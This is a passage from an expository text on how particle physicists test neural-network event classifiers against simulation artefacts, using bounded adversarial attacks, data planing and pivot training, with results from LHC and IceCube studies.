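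Clore and colleagues used the classifier to identify some mutations that can be enough to switch a protein's fold and others that only make AlphaFold mispredict it. This is close to the intervention on protein folds that Buckner proposed. A mutation that switches the real fold is evidence that the predictive feature is a real property of the protein. If only the prediction switches, AlphaFold is relying on a rule that does not hold for that protein.

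## Particle physics: attacks within the measurement uncertainty

Biochemists can check a predicted mutant by crystallising it, but particle physicists have no comparable check for a single collision, because the particles they look for decay almost at once and leave only lighter particles to measure. About 300 of the roughly 100 billion collisions in an hour at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) produce a Higgs boson (Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson, 2014, *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*), but nobody can say for certain which ones.

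Physicists therefore train classifiers on simulated collisions, or "events", then apply them to real ones. *Introduction to the Usage of Open Data from the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) explains that the labels come from the simulation, since physicists know which particles it created. An event is either signal (the process of interest) or background (other processes that look similar).

The simulation chains together programs for the collision, the resulting spray of particles and the detector's response. Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, warn that a network may learn to exploit any differences between signal and background that defects in these programs create. Like the two cameras' noise, such differences are artefacts that testing on held-out simulated events cannot reveal.

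### Checking one variable at a time

Physicists look for such defects by comparing simulated and real events in a control region, a selection of events that should contain hardly any signal. They compare the histograms of each input variable and usually also check the linear correlations between pairs of variables.

These checks can miss a defect in the simulator. Suppose that three variables each take the value 1 or $-1$, and that their product is 1 in 90% of simulated signal events and 50% of background events. A network that answers "signal" whenever the product is 1 keeps 90% of the simulated signal and rejects half the background. If the pattern is a defect of the simulator, and the product is 1 in only half of real signal events, the network is useless on real data. Yet every histogram and linear correlation agrees between simulated and real signal, because in both, each variable is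 1 half the time and no two variables are correlated.

Far more such patterns are possible in real classifiers. In *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, Nachman and Shimmin (2019) studied a network with about 200 inputs, which form 19,900 pairs and 1.3 million triples. They point out that the uncertainties on correlations across all the inputs are often unknown or impossible to measure.

Nachman and Shimmin's network classified jets, narrow sprays of particles, by whether they came from a Z boson, a heavy particle. Physicists judge such a classifier by how much it raises the significance of a discovery, which is roughly the number of signal events divided by the square root of the number of background events. A network that keeps 50% of the signal and 4% of the background multiplies the significance by $0.5/\sqrt{0.04}=2.5$, about the best this network achieved. Nachman and Shimmin then altered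 the measured momenta of the signal's particles by up to 1% and their angles by a similarly small amount, which lowered the significance by about 30%. Significance grows with the square root of the amount of data, so making up that loss would take about twice as many collisions.

In a second version, they trained another network to alter jets while leaving the mass and momentum of background jets almost unchanged. The altered background still agreed well with the ordinary simulation in the control region.

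### An attack that stays within the error bars

Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*, designed an attack to pass the usual checks. They give each input $x_i$ an uncertainty proportional to its size,

$$\sigma_i=f_i\,|x_i| ,$$

and let the attack move it by at most three times that amount. For particle tracks and jets, $f_i$ is 2% for transverse momentum (momentum at right angles to the beam), 0.1% for angles and zero for electric charge. A jet with a transverse momentum of 100 GeV, the usual unit, can therefore end up anywhere between 94 and 106.

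Within these limits, the attack tries to maximise

$$L_{\text{attack}}=L(\theta,x^{\text{adv}},y)-\lambda_1\,\chi^2(x,x^{\text{adv}})-\lambda_2\,\big\langle z_i^2\big\rangle,\qquad z_i=\frac{x_i^{\text{adv}}-x_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

The first term is the network's ordinary loss on the changed event $x^{\text{adv}}$. The second penalises visible changes in the histograms of the input variables. The third, which Flek and colleagues call a Gaussian prior, is the average squared change in units of the uncertainty, so it penalises large changes. They set both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, to 0.5 for at least the first two of their three tasks.

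The attack then takes 15 or 20 steps of projected gradient descent. With $\Pi$ again the projection, each has the form

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\left[x^{(t)}+\alpha\,e^{-z^2/2}\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L_{\text{attack}}\right].$$

The new factor, $e^{-z^2/2}$, shrinks an input's step more the further the input has moved from its original value. The step is full size at the original value, 61% of full size at one uncertainty away, 14% at two and 1% at three.

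As written, the prior doesn't discourage shifts in a single direction, although Flek and colleagues say it does, on the grounds that measurement errors should scatter around zero. It penalizes moving every event up by one uncertainty exactly as much as moving half of them up and half down. The histogram penalty has to prevent a common shift instead, which it can do because such a shift would move the whole histogram.

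### Results on three tasks

In the first task, a small network with 12 inputs classified events as pairs of top quarks or pairs of W bosons. In the second, a graph network used up to 50 particle tracks to classify a jet as coming from a quark or a gluon. In the third, a transformer predicted from the tracks whether the momentum carried off by invisible particles exceeded 60 GeV. All the events were simulated.

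The fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted label changes under attack, was 2% to 3% across the three tasks. Most of the events that changed label lay near the network's threshold.

For comparison, Flek and colleagues classified the events with simple cuts, which are fixed thresholds such as "more than two jets, the strongest above 60 GeV and the next above 40". They set the networks' thresholds to reject as much background as the cuts did. The table gives the share of signal that each method kept before and after the attack.

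| Task | Simple cuts | Network | Network retrained with attacked events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks or W bosons | 39.4% → 39.4% | 60.0% → 58.0% | 60.3% → 61.4% |
| Quark or gluon jets | 57.1% → 56.3% | 79.4% → 78.1% | 80.6% → 80.2% |
| Invisible momentum | 40.5% → 40.1% | 49.0% → 48.0% | 48.0% → 48.8% |

The networks lost one or two points, and the cuts lost less than one. The comparison favours the cuts, because the attack used the networks' gradients and did not target the cuts' thresholds. An attack on the cuts could flip many events with a jet just above or below 60 GeV. The quark and gluon cuts also had little performance to lose, since they kept 57.1% of quark jets and 50.9% of gluon jets, hardly better than guessing. Even under attack, every network kept more signal than the cuts did.

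Flek and colleagues also trained a second network of the same design to tell attacked events from unaltered ones. For top-quark events it scored an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and the results for the other tasks were also close to 0.5. This makes the attack hard to detect, but some difference must remain. If the original network's threshold stayed the same, 60.0% of unaltered top-quark events passed it and 58.0% of attacked ones did. Using that threshold as a detector would give an AUC of

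$$0.5+\frac{0.600-0.580}{2}=0.51 .$$

The second network missed even this small difference.

Retraining on a mixture of unaltered and attacked events recovered most of the lost performance. But the attacked test events were made by attacking the original network. The retrained networks may have different weaknesses that only a new attack would reveal, so the recovery is weak evidence that they are robust.

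### Limiting each event or the whole dataset

The fooling ratio depends heavily on what an attack may change, as two related attacks show. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, limit the change to each event separately. Their algorithm looks for the changed event that minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{x_i^{\text{adv}}-x_i}{s\,\sigma_i}\right)^2+\big(p(x^{\text{adv}})-g\big)^2 ,$$

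where $N$ is the number of inputs, $p$ is the network's score for its original answer, $g$ is the score the attacker wants, usually 0, and $s$ scales the uncertainties. Leaving the event alone costs at most 1, so the best solution never changes the inputs by more than $s\sigma_i$ on average (as a root mean square). If a change that small cannot lower the score enough, the network's answer stays the same. Raising $s$ until the answer flips gives each event its own measure of robustness.

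MiniFool applied this to real data from IceCube, an observatory with 5,160 light sensors in a cubic kilometre of Antarctic ice. In 2024 IceCube reported seven events that looked like tau neutrinos, against an expected background of 0.5. With an uncertainty of 10% on each recorded signal, close to the experiment's own, one of the seven changed label. The other six changed only at about ten times that uncertainty, when the errors would be as large as the signals themselves. In simulation, electron neutrinos that the network had mistaken for tau neutrinos usually changed label as easily as that one event, while correctly identified tau neutrinos were harder to change. The event may therefore be background, which is plausible because the chance of at least one background event when 0.5 are expected is $1-e^{-0.5}\approx39\%$.

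MiniFool does not limit how the dataset as a whole changes. It can shift the same variable in the same direction in every event, which distorts the histograms.

CONSERVAttack, which Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Shapes are not enough*, has the opposite limits. For each variable of each event, it tries many changes in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the one that least disturbs the dataset's histograms and linear correlations. It measures the change in the correlation matrix $C$ by

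$$\Delta_F=\frac{\|C_{\text{adv}}-C\|_F}{\|C\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It ignores the measurement uncertainty of the individual event. If one jet's momentum goes from 40 to 60 GeV and another's from 60 to 40, the histogram stays the same, though both jets have changed by far more than any plausible error.

| Attack | Limit on each event | Limit on the whole dataset | Events fooled |
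|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFool | Cost rises with change relative to uncertainty | None | 1 of 7 real candidates |
| CONSERVAttack | None based on uncertainty | Histograms and linear correlations | 89% and 67.5% on two simulated tasks |
| Flek, Jungs and colleagues | Three times the uncertainty | Histograms | 2–3% on three simulated tasks |

The two high figures need careful interpretation. The correlation matrix changed by about 18% on the second task, and Bechtle and colleagues give no threshold for a noticeable change. The new label may also be justified for some of the events that fooled the network. In a toy example, Bechtle and colleagues placed signal at the centre of a plane and background in a ring around it. Nearly all the background events that fooled the network had moved to the centre, where signal is much more common, so it was reasonable to classify them as signal.

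Unlike Flek and colleagues' attack, this one leaves traces that a trained detector can find. On a simulated Higgs task, discarding events a detector recognised as attacked reduced the fooling ratio to between 5% and 8%. Bechtle and colleagues also ran a detector on real collisions recorded in 2012 by the CMS experiment at the LHC. Even at strict thresholds, it classified about 80% of real events as unaltered, about the same share as for simulated events. This is modest evidence that the simulation's errors do not resemble this attack, but a detector trained on one attack could miss other kinds of error.

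### Evidence that networks recover known physics

An attack shows that a network depends on something fragile but does not identify what it is. Other experiments measure how much of a network's success can be explained by quantities that physicists already understand.

Baldi and colleagues simulated the production of a hypothetical heavy Higgs boson. They gave their networks 21 direct measurements, such as the momentum of each particle, or seven derived variables that physicists had worked out from theory, or both. The derived variables were masses. If a particle decays into two others with energies $E_1,E_2$ and momenta $\mathbf p_1,\mathbf p_2$, its mass follows from

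$$m^2=(E_1+E_2)^2-|\mathbf p_1+\mathbf p_2|^2 ,$$

in units where the speed of light is 1. The table gives AUCs for a network with one hidden layer and for a deep one.

| Inputs | Shallow network | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurements | 0.733 | 0.880 |
| Derived masses | 0.777 | 0.800 |
| Both | 0.816 | 0.885 |

The shallow network needed the masses that physicists had derived from the direct measurements, but the deep network gained almost nothing from them, which suggests that it had already extracted their information from the measurements. The deep network also did much better than the derived masses alone allowed, so it was using something else too. That could be either real physics that nobody had put into a formula or a quirk of the simulator. The test events came from the same simulation as the training events, so we can't tell which from the scores.

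Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2017), in *What is the Machine Learning?*, developed a way to find out how much a particular variable contributes. They call it data planing, after the woodworking tool. To plane away the mass $m$, they give each event $i$ the weight

$$w_i=\frac{1}{C}\left(\frac{d\sigma}{dm}\bigg|_{m=m_i}\right)^{-1},$$

where $d\sigma/dm$ describes how common that mass is among events of the same class and $C$ is a constant. In practice they use a histogram. If 100 signal events fall into one bin and 5,000 into another, each event in the first counts 50 times as much as one in the second. After weighting, both signal and background are spread evenly over all masses, so the mass no longer helps to separate them. They then train a new network on the weighted events and measure how much worse it does.

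Chang and colleagues simulated a hypothetical particle, the Z′, that decays into an electron and a positron. A deep network given only the energies and momenta of those two particles separated the Z′ from background with an AUC of 0.989. A new network trained on data with the mass planed away scored 0.494, no better than chance. This result was expected from theory, because in this version of the model signal and background differ only in mass.

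In a second version, the Z′ also affects the directions in which electrons and positrons fly. Planing away the mass now left even a simple linear network with an AUC of 0.627. Also planing away a measure of the difference in direction lowered the deep network's AUC to 0.532. Chang and colleagues suggest that planing in one more dimension would show whether the small remainder above 0.5 came from physics or from noise in the histograms.

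Planing removes everything that overlaps with the chosen variable, so a large drop in performance does not prove that the network computes that variable. Someone must also guess the variable first. An attack requires no such guess but does not identify the feature it exploits, so the two methods complement each other. If planing away well-understood variables reduces a network to chance, a separate artefact can contribute little to its performance. If the network still performs above chance, attacking it can show how fragile the unexplained performance is.

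Neither method checks whether the simulator models the variable correctly. If the simulator gave the Z′ the wrong mass, planing would still reduce the network's performance to chance. Boge, who discusses both studies in connection with his functional concept proxies, adds that artefacts of the simulation could correlate with the same features of the histograms.

### Training a classifier to ignore a variable

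When physicists suspect that the simulator gets a quantity wrong, they can try to stop the network from using it. Leaving that quantity out of the inputs may not be enough. The deep network in the Z′ example relied completely on the mass, even though the mass was not one of its inputs.

Planing is one solution. *Mass Agnostic Jet Taggers* (2019) describes a network trained on events with the jet mass planed away. Compared with the same network trained on ordinary events, its output depended much less on the mass, but its AUC was nearly 11% lower, at 0.778.

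Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe another approach, called "learning to pivot". A second network learns to predict the suspect quantity from the classifier's output, and training penalises the classifier when those predictions are accurate. The two networks train together, so the classifier's output gradually comes to contain little information about that quantity. The second network is also called an adversary, but it does not alter any inputs. A simpler variant replaces the second network with a direct penalty on the statistical dependence between the output and the quantity.

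These methods can reduce accuracy if the suspect quantity also carries real information. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues stress that the methods help only against errors that someone already suspects. In the three-variable example, a physicist who had never thought of the product would not know to remove it.

### Whether the worst case matters

Nachman and Shimmin compare their attack to a demon that stands between a collision and its measurement and changes whatever will confuse the network most. They accept that no such demon exists. There is no reason to expect a real error in the simulation to be the worst possible one, so critics can fairly ask why a physicist should care about the attack.

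They reply that the worst case sets a bound. If a network resists the attack, physicists can ignore simulation errors of the kind the attack covers. If the network fails, the damage is an upper limit on what realistic errors would do, and they may do much less. Flek and colleagues similarly present their one or two points as the edge of a range that depends on the assumed uncertainties, and don't claim that real analyses are biased by that much.

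The bound is less secure than this suggests. Calling the result an upper limit assumes that the attack was close to optimal, but a better attack might do more damage, as better attacks did to the hardened image classifiers.

A simulator's errors can also line up with a network's weaknesses more closely than the objection assumes. If the 10,000 weak coordinates differed between signal and background only in the simulator, a network would learn to add up those differences. On real data its accuracy would fall to chance, as it did with the third camera. The change from simulation to real data would hit the network where it is weakest, without a demon to choose the change, because the network learned from the simulator's errors.

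Real errors may not usually be this damaging, but the result means that physicists cannot assume they behave like random noise. An attack is a reasonable way to estimate how much damage they could do. Bechtle and colleagues propose comparing the fooling ratio, after a detector has removed the events it recognises, with the uncertainties that physicists already include. If the ratio is larger, they would look for an overlooked error and, if they found none, add an extra uncertainty. Adding this uncertainty could overstate the problem, since it would be based on a worst case rather than a typical error.

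### What only real collisions can show

Flek and colleagues' attack would give the same result whether the fragile features came from nature or from the simulator, but it does limit how much of the network's performance could depend on them. In the top-quark task, most of the network's advantage over the cuts survived. Before the attack, the network kept 20.6 points more signal than the cuts did, and afterwards it kept 18.6 points more.

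A feature that survives such an attack may still be an artefact. In the three-variable example, a change of a few per cent cannot turn 1 into $-1$, so an attack within the error bars would not change the network's answers, even though the pattern exists only in the simulator.

Real collisions can expose both kinds of artefact if physicists have a sample whose composition they know by other means. Suppose a network should keep 60% of top-quark events according to the simulation but keeps only 58% of real ones. With about 2,400 real top-quark events, that difference would be two standard errors. Physicists could then correct the simulation or widen their uncertainty. This check is hardest in searches for new particles, because physicists have no confirmed real events to compare with the simulation.

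Physicists can also train a network on real collisions without labelling each one. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues describe a method that uses two mixed samples, one richer in signal than the other. If signal events look the same in both samples, and so do background events, the samples differ only in their proportion of signal. A network that learns to tell the samples apart must therefore learn what distinguishes signal from background. It cannot learn the simulator's defects from real collisions, but it can still learn the detector's.

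A second detector would help with those. ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the LHC, run similar analyses independently and keep unpublished results from each other. This is like photographing the cats and dogs with a third camera. But if both experiments train their networks on events from the same collision simulator, they can still share its mistakes.
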